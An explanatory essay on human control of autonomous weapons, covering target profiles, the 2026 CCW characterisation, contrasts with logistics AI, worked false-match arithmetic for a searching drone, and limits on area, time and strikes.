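# Human control of AI weapons whose targets and effects are hard to anticipate

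## How a weapon can strike a target its user did not choose

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and strikes targets without further human intervention. Suppose an officer has reports of enemy armour moving somewhere along a valley road. The officer launches a small winged munition, sets it to circle over ten kilometres of the road for an hour, and turns to other work. Forty minutes later the munition's infrared sensor detects a hot shape that fits its stored description of an armoured vehicle, and the munition dives and explodes. The officer never saw that vehicle, which may not have been in the valley at the moment of launch.

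Armed forces have used weapons of this general type for decades, mostly in simple forms such as mines. Cheap drones and AI have widened the range of targets these weapons can detect and the areas they can search. Since 2014, states have discussed them in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 states parties that restricts or bans weapons whose effects are excessively injurious or indiscriminate. Much of the debate there concerns cases like the officer's, in which a person started the attack but a later sensor reading determined what the munition hit.

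### From sensor reading to explosion

Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-profit that presses for public scrutiny of weapons, described the mechanism in a 2019 discussion paper, *Target profiles*. Sensors collect data about the surroundings, and a machine checks the data against a set of conditions called the target profile. If the data meet the conditions, the weapon applies force at a particular time and place. Moyes called this the "sensor-analysis-force process". The reading or event that makes the weapon apply force is the trigger, and no person examines the sensor reading before the weapon does so.

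The analysis can be very crude. In a common kind of anti-personnel mine, the sensor is a pressure plate and a spring does the analysis. A weight of more than about 10 kilograms compresses the spring and the mine explodes, so its whole target profile is "weight greater than 10 kg". Other weapons in service have target profiles based on the heat shape of a vehicle, the sound of a ship or the radar signature of an incoming missile. The munition over the valley follows the same sequence, with a more elaborate analysis of an infrared image.

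On Moyes's description, the munition simply attacks the source of a certain pattern of sensor data, so the word "select" can mislead by suggesting that it understands what an enemy vehicle is. Its designers chose that pattern to represent the intended target, but things that nobody wanted to hit may also match it.

### Aiming at a place and aiming at a kind of thing

With rifles, artillery shells and ordinary aircraft bombs, by contrast, a commander judges that the intended target is at a certain place at a certain time, and the weapon applies force there and then. The target can be anything, because the weapon contains no description of it. With a mine or the valley munition, the commander accepts a description of a kind of thing and sets an area and a period, and the weapon's sensors determine exactly where and when it applies force. Moyes described this as the difference between applying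 force to a "where and when" and applying it to a "what".

Weapons aimed at a place and time also hit the wrong things. Intelligence can be faulty, a shell can fall short, and a computer may do part of the aiming. An artillery crew can kill people it did not know were there. But someone judged that the target was at that spot, and an investigator can later examine whether that judgement was sound. The officer in the valley could not have made any judgement about the particular vehicle.

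Commanders often use a weapon that finds its own target because they do not know exactly where the target is. If a commander knew where enemy vehicles were, a shell might be enough. The military advantages Moyes listed include hitting objects whose location the commander does not know, striking whatever enters an area over a long period, and reacting faster than a person could. He added that such a weapon may need less explosive force than the alternatives because it can strike more precisely. Requiring the user to know the exact target in advance would therefore remove much of the reason for using these weapons, so the dispute is mostly about how much else the user must know.

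The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) is a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law protecting people in war. According to its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), users do not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger a strike. Nor will they know precisely when and where the strike will happen, or whom and what it will affect, and how. The same warhead will have different effects on an empty stretch of road and beside a queue at a petrol station, and the user cannot tell in advance which it will be.

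The ICRC rejects describing the system as making a "decision", as proponents of these weapons commonly do, because a human being always decides to launch the weapon and carry out the attack. The officer chose a type of vehicle, a length of road and an hour, and in doing so decided on every strike that could follow.

### Weapons already in service

A landmine lies where soldiers put it and explodes when something presses on it or pulls its tripwire. A ship's close-in missile defence detects an incoming missile by radar and fires on it within seconds, usually while a sailor who can stop the system watches. A loitering munition such as the Israeli Harpy NG flies for up to nine hours over an area its operators have designated and attacks radars that match its parameters. Some attack drones fly the last stretch to a target without a pilot steering.

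The ICRC does not count a weapon as autonomous if it only locks on to a target that a person has already defined. It does count mines, certain loitering munitions, close-in defences, sensor-fused munitions (some of which search for the heat of armoured vehicles), and the active protection systems that shoot down projectiles heading for a tank.

Actual use has been narrower than the list suggests. The ICRC reports that militaries typically use these weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep them out. Many of the weapons are fixed in place, and almost all have an operator who supervises in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and their consequences led states to restrict them and many states to ban anti-personnel mines. The ICRC campaigns for new binding rules and has no obvious motive to play the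 problem down, so its account of mostly cautious use deserves some trust. It also says this caution is eroding as armed forces bring AI into targeting, develop swarms and buy loitering munitions for offensive use against a wider range of targets.

It is much harder to establish how far recent wars have already gone past the older pattern. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that countries are already using weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* (September 2026) described alarm over lethal autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. In March, the Indian news site ThePrint had made a weaker claim, calling the weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza "semi-autonomous" and "AI-assisted". A reader can't tell from either label whether a person picked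 the target of any given strike.

The Turkish outlet Anews also said in a November 2026 explainer that public information does not always establish how far people were involved in individual attacks. One likely reason is that some weapons have an autonomous mode alongside others, and the wreckage may look the same whichever mode the operator used. It seems safe to say that weapons able to pick their own targets are in service and in use, but the public record mostly doesn't show how often soldiers let them do so in places where civilians live.

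### Autonomy, AI and remote control

Autonomy, AI and remote control are different things, and treating them as one causes much confusion. Autonomy here refers to whether a person or the weapon picks the individual target. AI is a family of techniques for building software. Remote control means operating a machine from a distance, and a machine may or may not be operated this way, whatever software it runs.

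The pressure mine is therefore autonomous, although it contains no AI and need not contain any electronics. A remotely piloted drone may use AI to steady its camera and plan its route while its pilot decides on every strike. Conn (2025) points out that autonomous functions are widespread in modern weapons, from navigation and obstacle avoidance to target identification. The ICRC does not classify something as an autonomous weapon system on the basis of autonomous navigation alone. Armed forces also use AI outside weapons, including for logistics, surveillance and intelligence analysis, according to an ICRC question-and-answer page on military AI.

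Decision-support systems, which analyse data and recommend targets to a person who decides, also fall outside the definition of autonomous weapons. *Target Selection by Machines*, an August 2026 article from the Lieber Institute, West Point's law-of-war centre, treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition. This capacity separates autonomous weapons from decision-support systems and from weapons that only carry force to a target a human has chosen in advance.

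The same drone can strike a target its pilot chose or one the pilot did not. If the pilot marks a particular truck and the drone follows it after the radio link drops, the pilot chose the target. If the pilot sends the drone over a ridge to hit whatever truck it finds there, the pilot chose only a kind of target. The airframe and warhead may be identical in both cases, and perhaps most of the software too.

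AI still matters because it changes what a target profile can be. A spring can register only weight, but software trained on images can pick out a type of vehicle against a cluttered background. This makes it practical to send a weapon to search places where a cruder sensor would be useless. The software can also make the weapon's behaviour harder to predict or explain.

### Drawing the boundary

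The United States Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage (apply force to) targets without further intervention by an operator. The definition includes weapons that an operator can override, so a ship's defensive gun qualifies even when a sailor is ready to shut it off. The ICRC's definition is similar. *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) calls this the standard view and notes that it covers landmines, missile interceptors, and purely mechanical devices as well as the most sophisticated AI.

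Some governments have preferred much narrower definitions of autonomy. British military doctrine in 2017 reserved the word "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing them. Germany proposed to the CCW a definition based on systems that reason about a changing situation without pre-defined goals. Lundgren and Wood object that definitions like the British one seem designed to serve a political aim and cover too little to help debate.

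The objection is a good one as far as foresight is concerned, because the officer knows no more about the particular vehicle when the munition runs on simple rules than when it runs on something more sophisticated. But the narrower definitions do reflect a real difference, since a person can state a mine's trigger in a few words and may be unable to state a complex system's trigger at all. Moyes accepted that predictability matters but did not make it part of the definition. It seems better, as he did, to settle which weapons are under discussion and then ask how predictable each one is.

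The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, where states negotiate on the subject, agreed its own working characterisation on 4 September 2026, in a non-binding report adopted by consensus. As Lundgren and Wood quote it, the text covers any system that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" without its human operator intervening. An earlier draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), described a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. Under that wording, a camera on one drone and a missile on another could together form a single weapon system.

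Shortly before the adoption, the group's chair read out how the group understood the paragraph, according to an automatic United Nations transcript that is not an official record. The chair explained that the words "is capable of" apply to everything that follows them, and that neither the purpose a system was designed for nor its primary function matters. The group had considered wording about design purpose and primary function but had not adopted it. By this test, a munition that its maker sells for pilot-guided attacks fits the characterisation if it can also find and strike lethal targets by itself.

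The chair also explained that a system stays within the characterisation if its user names a class of targets, such as tanks, and the system determines which tanks to strike. The chair contrasted this with a "specific group of targets" that the people planning or carrying out the attack have themselves determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. This implies that a weapon sent against such a formation can fall outside the characterisation. For the officer, the difference is between "any armoured vehicle on this road" and "the six vehicles our scouts are watching at the bridge". The chair's explanation does not address the technical question of whether a munition's sensors could keep to those six and ignore a seventh that drove up.

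Reactions to the wording differed. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had called the version in the July draft "workable and principled" and urged states not to weaken it. After the final session, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots complained to Reuters that states had substantially diluted the text in the last hours. Lundgren and Wood find the result far too broad. They argue that an interceptor that only ever fires at missiles is still capable of engaging a target in a way that results in loss of life, because debris can fall on an inhabited area. That breadth may be awkward for a treaty about lethal weapons, but it is less of a problem for an inquiry into foresight, since falling debris is the kind of effect a user has to think about beforehand.

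The characterisation defines a class of weapons, but whether a particular use of one is lawful depends on international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs how armed conflict is fought and whom it protects, and applies to these weapons as it does to others. Distinction requires parties to a conflict to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Precautions require people who plan or decide on an attack to do what is feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimise, civilian harm.

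## Why applying force differs from logistics and route finding

Armed forces use AI for many jobs besides striking targets, and in most of them few people insist that the user foresee each output. *Artificial Intelligence Beyond Weapons* (Grand-Clément, 2023), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), lists 18 military tasks that come before anyone selects or strikes a target. The study covers ordinary jobs such as predicting which spare parts a unit will need and recommending a road for its trucks. Comparing these two jobs with the officer's munition over the valley road helps show how a strike differs from them, and how much of that difference is only one of degree.

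### Spare parts, a route and a strike

Forecasting software for spare parts works from records. Sensors on an aircraft log engine temperatures, the loads on the airframe and the weather it flies through. The software compares these logs with the repair history of similar aircraft and estimates which parts will fail soon. The US Air Force has a system of this kind called PANDA, as Wood, Robbins and colleagues note in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). A route finder starts from a map and from reports of traffic, damage and weather, and searches for the path that costs least in time, fuel or risk. The munition compares what its sensor detects with a target profile. An ordinary case of each looks like this:

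| | Forecasting spare parts | Choosing a truck's route | Selecting a target to strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user specifies | The fleet, the period and the acceptable risk of running out | The destination, the vehicle, the deadline and any roads to avoid | A target profile, an area and a period |
| What the machine fills in | Which parts to order, how many and when | Every turn between start and destination | Which object to hit, where and when |
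| Who can check the output before it takes effect | Supply staff, who see the order, and mechanics, who see the old part | The planner with a map, then the driver on the road | Nobody, unless a supervisor is watching and has time to stop the weapon |
| Whether anyone can undo an error | Usually, with another order | Usually, by turning back | No |
| Who suffers from an error | Mostly the unit, through idle vehicles and wasted money | Mostly the crew and the people waiting for the load | Whoever is in or near the object, including civilians |

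### What changes when the output is a strike

A forecast or a route is a proposal that has no effect until someone acts on it. A clerk who sees an order for 4,000 fuel pumps, where the unit usually needs 40, can query it the next morning. By contrast, *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains that an autonomous weapon can apply force for a period after launch without a person's direct approval. The officer who launched it learns which target it selected when it explodes. Any death is irreversible, but here the officer also loses the time in which someone might have caught the mistake.

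Errors in logistics and errors in applying force also harm different people. An army that orders the wrong parts soon finds out, because its own vehicles stop running, and it has good reason to fix the software. The people in a car struck by mistake had no say in the choice of weapon or its settings, and may not be alive to report the error. If nobody inspects the wreck, the army may record the strike as a success and leave the target profile unchanged.

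Enemy soldiers have a strong reason to mislead a weapon that is searching for them. They can hide vehicles under netting, build decoys or park among civilian cars. A 2021 paper from the Australian Department of Defence described AI as better and much faster than people at finding items in a cluttered background, but open to deception. Enemies also interfere with logistics, though usually less directly. Wood and colleagues point out that an adversary may change conditions in ways that a maintenance schedule trained on past data does not cover. An enemy who speeds up the fighting makes a forecast of engine wear less accurate as a side effect, whereas a decoy tank is built to attract fire.

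The law also treats these tasks differently. The ICRC's position paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict* holds that combatants must make context-specific judgements about the attacks they carry out, and cannot transfer this responsibility to a machine or software. No comparable rule requires a considered judgement about each shipment of spare parts. PACE, the parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, has concluded that users must be able to adjust or cancel a weapon's effects if necessary, which they can do only if they can reasonably foresee how it will react. The ICRC's concern extends beyond force to decisions on whom to detain and for how long. It wants careful thought about human judgement in these decisions too, because they have serious consequences for people's lives and fall under specific rules of humanitarian law.

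### Relying on an opaque route finder

Few drivers could explain how a route finder ranks roads, and few need to. Checking a route is much easier than finding the best one. A planner can see on a map that a route avoids a weak bridge, whatever method produced it. People also make millions of journeys in similar conditions, so they soon learn if a route finder is unreliable. The driver stays at the wheel, shares the consequences and can ignore a clearly dangerous instruction. If a road on the route is closed, the driver usually loses an hour.

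Most of this does not apply to the munition. The officer can check the target profile and the area beforehand, but never sees a proposed target. Experience builds up slowly because battles are rarer than journeys and vary more. It is also harder to interpret. A driver knows at once whether the truck has arrived, while an army may struggle to establish who was in a burnt-out vehicle. The munition also has no one on board who could use local knowledge to notice a mistake.

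Weapons differ in how badly they fail these tests. A ship's close-in missile defence keeps several of the route finder's advantages when the ship is far from civilian traffic. Few other things at sea approach as low and fast as a missile, the crew can run the system against practice targets, and the sailors aboard suffer much of the harm if it fails. A captain can reasonably rely on the system without having read its code, because the captain has a good idea of what will set it off and what will happen next. A planner gets the same kind of understanding from looking at a route on a map. This understanding is much harder to get with a weapon that searches mixed traffic for a pattern its user cannot fully describe.

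Opacity also causes trouble in logistics. The experts Grand-Clément consulted said that, in preventive maintenance, people find it harder to contest a result the software cannot explain, which leads to either distrust or over-reliance. Wood and colleagues point out that data are often lost when aircraft crash, so the records used to train a forecasting tool may contain few examples of the failures that matter most. If the tool misses such a failure, a crew that trusts its forecast could die.

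### Ambushes, shared data and shared models

If a route finder always sends supply convoys down the fastest road, an enemy who notices can ambush a convoy and kill soldiers. A route finder can therefore make irreversible errors and be exploited by an opponent, two features that are supposed to distinguish weapons. Bad routes can also harm civilians. Wood and colleagues warn that software which plans flights for refuelling aircraft could endanger civilian aircraft or people on the ground, though they think simple limits on where the refuelling aircraft operate might deal with the problem.

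Even when the convoy is ambushed, the route finder differs from the munition. A planner could have studied the route before the convoy left and asked the scouts about it. The deaths also required enemy soldiers to decide to fire, whereas no person makes a decision between the munition's analysis and its explosion. These differences are a good reason to hold the munition to a stricter standard, but they do not make the route finder safe. A planner who sends trucks through contested territory needs to know far more about how the software weighs risk than one who sends them between two depots at home.

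Attacks also rely on information produced for logistics. Grand-Clément concluded that preparatory tasks affect how targets are later selected and struck, and her list of tasks suggests how. Software that analyses civilian traffic can help planners choose a road for their own forces, but traffic trends are also used to estimate how many civilians a strike would harm. If the software wrongly shows a road as empty after dark, a truck driver loses twenty minutes in a queue of cars, while a commander who relies on the same data to approve an attack there may kill the people in that queue. A faulty forecast of ammunition stocks could do similar damage if it led planners to think that only the larger bombs were available.

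A single model can do both kinds of work. For example, the same image-recognition software might count trucks in a friendly depot and trigger a munition. The ICRC observes that software of the type now being developed for automatic target recognition could either control a weapon or support the people who choose targets. Wood and colleagues write in a footnote that a system that analyses intelligence and a system that nominates targets may make exactly the same mistakes equally often, and that the problem is bigger in one case only because the output has more serious consequences.

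### Function, consequence or technology

If the same model can be used for both logistics and applying force, the technology is a poor basis for distinguishing the two. This is close to the main argument of *Stop Saying "AI"*. Wood and colleagues examined different kinds of military AI, from facial recognition to software that searches the Pentagon's policy documents, and found that each raised its own problems. Facial recognition may be biased against some ethnic groups. A tool that translates and summarises intercepted radio traffic raises little concern about bias based on appearance, but may flag a harmless local expression as suspicious. Because a criticism of one kind of system does not always apply to another, they want people to name the system they mean instead of talking about "AI".

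The argument is a good warning against loose generalisation, but some concerns carry over from logistics to the use of force. The paper's account of maintenance software includes poor performance when conditions differ from the training data, which is also a common worry about learned target recognition. The same fault can occur in both, but they differ in how much harm it does and whether anyone can catch it in time.

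Singling out tasks by their consequences would cover the ambushed convoy and the misjudged traffic figure, but it would also cover almost everything else in war, since even a late delivery of brake pads can indirectly cause deaths. Grand-Clément asked which tasks, if any, could tolerate more error from AI than others, and left the question open. In the ICRC's view, human control matters especially for tasks that pose risks to life and are governed by specific rules of humanitarian law. These include attacks and many decisions about detention, but not deliveries of brake pads.

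David Deptula, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, was the principal attack planner for the 1991 air campaign against Iraq. He told the military news site Task & Purpose in 2026 that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, and AI that controls it. This distinction is fairly easy to apply, because it depends on whether a person still decides on the strike after seeing the software's output. But it doesn't account for people who approve whatever the software recommends. In March 2026, *AI-based targeting in armed conflict*, a paper by the campaign group Article 36, called for rules to stop AI-driven systems from serving as the primary basis for life-and-death decisions. The concern also applies to software that only recommends targets.

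It still seems best to draw a firm line by function, at the use of force, because after that point no person is sure to have a chance to correct the machine. For other uses, the consequences of an error are a better guide to how much care is needed. Planning a route through contested country would need much more care than forecasting demand for oil filters, even though the forecasting software may be more complicated.

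Another objection is that the comparison looks at the weapon in isolation. CNA, an American defence research organisation, argued in *AI and Autonomy in War* (2018) that common fears about these technologies ignore that armed forces use their systems as part of a larger process for delivering force. Before the officer launched anything, analysts may have studied the valley, a commander may have set rules for opening fire, and someone may have asked whether civilians used the road. On this view, the foresight can come from the organisation rather than from one officer's understanding of one munition. That is partly right, and it probably explains much of the cautious record of older systems. But the people doing this earlier work can only describe the traffic they expect, so they cannot identify the minibus that turns onto the road half an hour after launch.

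### The case that autonomous weapons reduce harm

Russia defends autonomous weapons partly on humanitarian grounds. At a CCW preparatory meeting in September 2026, its delegate said the weapons have big advantages that can significantly reduce the negative impact of their use, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. The delegate saw no convincing argument for new restrictions or bans, since existing law applies in full. Russia accepted that human control is important for complying with that law but wanted each state to choose its own forms of control. The delegate offered no evidence that the weapons reduce harm, and Russia is fighting a war in which limits on them would be inconvenient.

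A better case for the same conclusion, which does not depend on Russia, is that nobody is aboard an uncrewed munition, so its designers can set a demanding threshold for attack and accept that some munitions will come down without attacking, whereas a frightened soldier may shoot first. Software also does not get tired or take revenge. Even the ICRC, which wants new limits, accepts that technologies for more precise attacks may help reduce civilian harm, though it adds that the results depend on how people use them. Persi Paoli, Afina and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, see potential for AI to improve compliance with humanitarian law, for example by building detailed proportionality assessments into command decisions.

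That last example, however, concerns a different kind of system, and praise, like criticism, does not always carry over from one kind to another. Software that helps a commander assess an attack may well save lives, but that is not evidence about a weapon that picks its own target after the commander has turned to other work.

Suppose an army could show that its munition hits the wrong thing less often than its soldiers do. In trials, the soldiers chose wrongly in 5 cases out of 100, and did so equally often on empty roads and near markets. The munition chose wrongly in only 2 cases out of 100, but 90 of its trials took place on empty roads, and both errors came from the 10 trials near markets. If these rates held up, the munition would be better than the soldiers on an empty road, but near a market it would be wrong one time in five, four times as often as the soldiers. A commander who knew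 only the averages might use it near a market, where soldiers would make fewer errors.

*Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* (2024), an article in a journal of military ethics, defends these weapons against the common criticism that they cannot reliably tell combatants from civilians. It argues that reliability is not a simple measure, because it depends on the context and the user. This is a fair objection to a blanket claim that the weapons are unreliable, and equally to a single low error rate quoted in their favour.

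A lower error rate can also mean more harm if the number of strikes rises. An error rate of 5 per cent over 200 strikes gives 10 mistakes, while 2 per cent over 1,000 strikes gives 20, and cheap munitions make the larger number of strikes more likely. Copies of the same software share the same faults, so a flaw in a target profile, unlike one soldier's misjudgement, which may happen only once, can recur in every munition an army launches that day before anyone notices.

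The hardest case for the critics would be a munition that did better than soldiers in every setting where the army meant to use it, with good data to show this. Much of the worry about foresight would disappear, even if nobody could explain the software, because the commander would know roughly what to expect in each setting. Refusing to use the weapon would lead to more deaths. The commander would still have a duty to judge each attack, because the commander must answer for that attack, and an error rate only describes many strikes taken together. The ICRC also objects on ethical grounds that moral responsibility and human dignity require human agency in decisions to use force. Better data would not settle whether this should outweigh a real reduction in deaths, because that is a disagreement about values. The case is mostly hypothetical for now. Establishing it would require error rates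 from actual use, broken down by setting, and the public record often does not even show whether a person picked the target.

### Attitudes in nine countries

Members of the public also distinguish between force and other military uses of AI, though less sharply than campaigners might expect. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The polling firm Ipsos ran it online between 28 January and 2 March 2026. Respondents rated six military uses of AI on a scale from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate".

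Half of the uses were non-lethal: finding enemy supply routes in satellite images, recommending safe evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. The lethal uses were identifying targets for future air strikes, suggesting attack options during combat, and operating a defence system that detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention. Within each group, the researchers arranged the uses from decision support to full autonomy. The two groups can overlap, since an army that has found an enemy supply route may well bomb it.

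In every country, respondents on average rated the non-lethal uses higher than the lethal ones and the autonomous lethal system lowest. British respondents gave the evacuation routes an average of 4.94 and the autonomous system 3.89, a gap of 1.05 points. This is about 0.6 of a standard deviation, the usual measure of how widely individual answers spread. The gap was 0.95 points in Germany, 0.84 in the United States and only 0.27 in Taiwan. Britain was the only country where the autonomous system's average was below 4, the midpoint of the scale.

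Jungherr and colleagues also measured moral opposition to lethal autonomy and tested how well it predicted these ratings. They used standardised coefficients so that predictors on different scales could be compared. Across all six uses, moral opposition had practically no association with the ratings (−0.02, 95 per cent interval −0.04 to 0.01), while belief in the benefits of AI had a coefficient of 0.63. For the autonomous lethal system alone, the coefficient for moral opposition was −0.17 (interval −0.21 to −0.13), and for belief in AI's benefits it was 0.74. The researchers had not registered this second analysis in advance, so it carries less weight than the first. Still, it suggests that people who object to machines killing on their own do not extend the objection to military AI in general, which fits drawing a line by what the AI does better than drawing one around the technology itself.

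The survey only loosely tests the comparison with logistics. None of the items concerned spare parts, and a "safe evacuation route" sounds more like a rescue than a supply run. The autonomous system was defensive, and the researchers expect that an offensive weapon would have drawn stronger moral opposition. The researchers also left out Ukraine and other active conflict zones, where people have the most at stake.

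Better survey questions would not settle the argument either, because a popular weapon can still be unlawful or unpredictable. The respondents had no error rates to consider, and their answers depend heavily on the wording. American respondents gave an average of 6.05 out of 7 to the statement that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. They rated the system that destroys enemy units without human intervention 4.31 on average, slightly on the side of appropriate.

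## Target profiles and limits on where and how long a weapon searches

How often a munition hits the wrong thing depends on what fits its target profile and how many such things are nearby when it searches. Designers largely settle the profile before an army buys the weapon. The number of things nearby that fit it can change by the hour, as traffic on a road does, and most limits a user can set reduce how many of them come within range of the weapon's sensors.

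### Why a profile differs from the intention behind it

A target profile is a stand-in for an idea such as "enemy soldier", and Article 36 uses mines to show how it can also match other people and things. An anti-personnel mine is intended for enemy soldiers, but a weight of more than about 10 kilograms triggers it, so farmers, cattle and cars can set it off too. Using a stiffer spring to raise that limit would not solve the problem, because a farmer may weigh as much as a soldier.

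An anti-vehicle mine typically takes more than 150 kilograms to set off, but a person on foot can also trigger one. The mine responds to the force on its plate, and a person landing from a jump exerts far more force than one standing still. Sports scientists at Loughborough University ran tests for a 2001 report by the British organisation Landmine Action and found that someone jumping down from the back of a van could press hard enough to set off such a mine, and that a child could do it by skipping.

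States have already negotiated over mismatches of this kind. When they drafted the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which bans anti-personnel mines, they had to deal with anti-vehicle mines with anti-handling devices, which make them explode if someone tampers with them. CCW states later argued about anti-vehicle mines with very sensitive fuses. In both cases the worry was that a weapon meant for vehicles would kill people on foot.

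Heat, sound and radar give designers more information about an object than weight does. A profile based on engine heat alone covers tanks, buses and tractors, so some anti-armour munitions, such as the BONUS, narrow the profile by combining heat with shape. But a 2010 legal commentary that Article 36 quotes said it was not known what analysis anyone had done to compare such profiles with those of common civilian objects. Sound can be more specific. If designers program a weapon with the acoustic signature of a particular warship, few other objects are likely to match. A radar profile can include an object's speed and direction, which helps to separate an incoming missile from an airliner.

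A munition with a narrow target profile may fail to attack a tank that has a cold engine or branches tied over its turret, because the tank no longer fits the profile. If designers loosen the profile to include that tank, more lorries will also fit. No setting removes both errors as long as some lorries resemble a tank more closely in the sensor data than some tanks do. The cruder the profile, the more tightly the user has to control where the weapon operates.

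To do that, the user has to know what else will set the weapon off. Article 36 gives the example of a munition that responds to vehicle engines in general but was tested only on certain armoured vehicles. If the testers told the commander that it attacks armoured vehicles, their description would match the tests but mislead the commander about what else the weapon could attack.

A single accuracy figure can be similarly misleading. Russia told the CCW in 2003 that modern anti-vehicle mines had fuses able to classify a target with a probability above 0.95. Even if that was right, the figure alone could not predict how many civilian vehicles the mines would destroy, because that number also depends on what drives over them.

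### Tanks, lorries and a 1% error

An invented example shows how much the traffic matters. An armed drone searches a road for tanks and carries enough missiles to strike everything that matches its target profile. The profile matches 95% of the tanks within sensor range and, by mistake, 1% of the civilian lorries. In ten hours the drone meets 5 tanks and 500 lorries.

On average, the drone would correctly match 95% of the 5 tanks, or 4.75, and wrongly match 1% of the 500 lorries, or 5. Only 4.75 of every 9.75 matches, or 49%, would be tanks. Slightly more than half of the strikes would therefore hit lorries, although a commander who had heard only that the drone recognises 95% of tanks and correctly ignores 99% of lorries might expect nearly every strike to hit a tank. The share of false matches is this high because lorries outnumber tanks on this road by a hundred to one. Screening healthy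 people for a rare disease can produce a high share of false positives for the same reason.

If the false-match rate rises from 1% to 3%, the drone hits 15 lorries and the share of tanks among its hits falls to 24%. An increase of two percentage points might look minor in a test report, but it triples the number of lorries hit. The rate can easily change by that much when a profile learned from images taken in one place is used in another with different vehicles and weather.

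The expected number of false matches in a search is the number of lorries per hour, times the number of hours, times the false-match rate. With 50 lorries an hour and a rate of 1%, a 30-minute search has 50 × 0.5 × 0.01, or 0.25, expected false matches. Each lorry has a 0.99 chance of not matching, so the chance that all 25 pass safely is 0.99²⁵, or about 0.78. The drone therefore has about a 22% chance of hitting at least one lorry in half an hour, and a chance above 99% over ten hours.

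This calculation assumes that encounters are independent, meaning that if one lorry matches the profile, the next is no more likely to match. In real traffic, they often aren't independent. Suppose the 25 lorries travel in five convoys of five identical vehicles, and either all the lorries in a convoy match or none do. The expected number of false matches is still 0.25, but the chance of any falls to about 5%, and when it happens the drone destroys the whole convoy. A commander could therefore use the drone many times without incident and come to trust it before it makes such a mistake.

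The table below compares several changes to the original ten-hour search, assuming that every match is a hit and that tanks and lorries turn up at random at steady average rates.

| Change | Tanks hit (expected) | Lorries hit (expected) | Share of hits that are tanks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.75 | 5 | 49% |
| False-match rate of 3% | 4.75 | 15 | 24% |
| Stricter profile, matching 70% of tanks and 0.1% of lorries | 3.5 | 0.5 | 88% |
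| Search of 30 minutes | 0.24 | 0.25 | 49% |
| Cap of one strike | 0.49 | 0.51 | 49% |
| Two lorries an hour instead of 50 | 4.75 | 0.2 | 96% |

The shorter search spares 19 out of 20 tanks as well as 19 out of 20 lorries. It protects civilians by reducing the number of strikes, but each strike is as likely to be a mistake as before. A cap of one strike has the same effect. To make each strike less likely to be a mistake, the weapon needs a better profile or a road with fewer lorries on it. Article 36 similarly points out that when a weapon strikes only once, its chance of hitting a military vehicle may depend directly on how many civilian vehicles are in the area.

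The stricter profile's drawback in the table is that it lets 1.5 of the 5 tanks through instead of 0.25. An army hunting a few tanks in a busy district may readily accept that. The crew of a ship under missile attack probably would not, since one missed missile could sink the ship. They have more reason to keep a broad profile and clear other traffic from the surrounding air and sea.

### Limits on area, time and number of strikes

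*Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes three kinds of control over such a weapon. Controls on the weapon's parameters of use restrict its target types, where and how long it operates, and its effects, and include mechanisms that shut it down. Controls on the environment keep civilians out of the area where the weapon operates or restrict its use to places away from them. Controls through human–machine interaction let people supervise the weapon and intervene. In the drone example, the search time and the cap on strikes are parameters of use, while the number of lorries per hour is part of the environment.

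Boulanin and colleagues argue that most foreseeable uses need all three kinds of control, in a mix that depends on the circumstances. Commanders set parameters before launch based on what they know at the time, but most battlefields change. If the enemy can jam the radio link, supervision may fail when it is needed, so the commander has to set narrower target types and a smaller area from the start. Supervision also has other problems. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence systems attacked friendly forces while their crews were supervising them.

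The experts at the workshop behind the study disagreed about why limits are necessary. Some thought limits compensate for immature technology, so a more sophisticated weapon would need less control by its user. Others held that the law requires human judgement about each attack, however good the technology becomes. The drone example gives some support to the first view. Cutting the drone's false-match rate from 1% to 0.1% spares as many lorries as cutting its search from ten hours to one, and doesn't reduce the number of tanks it finds if the profile is otherwise as good. But even a drone that never mistook a lorry for a tank could fire at a tank that had stopped beside a school bus.

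A limit on area works best when the user knows something about the area. A small box around a track that only the enemy uses improves the odds that each strike hits the enemy, much as having fewer lorries did in the table, but a box of the same size around a crossroads may worsen them. As the area grows, the user usually knows less about each part of it. The relevant area is where the sensors can trigger a strike, which may be much smaller than the weapon's range. A munition might fly 80 kilometres and search only the last five. Even then, the boundary restricts only the weapon, so a family could still drive across it.

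A weapon can operate for a long time without covering a wide area. The ICRC's *Views of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2016) identified two weapons with more freedom than most. Loitering munitions can search a wide area for long periods, whereas an encapsulated torpedo stays still under water for long periods and can then attack on its own. The torpedo covers a smaller area, but a great deal may change around it while it waits, and it is hard to send a stop signal to a weapon under water.

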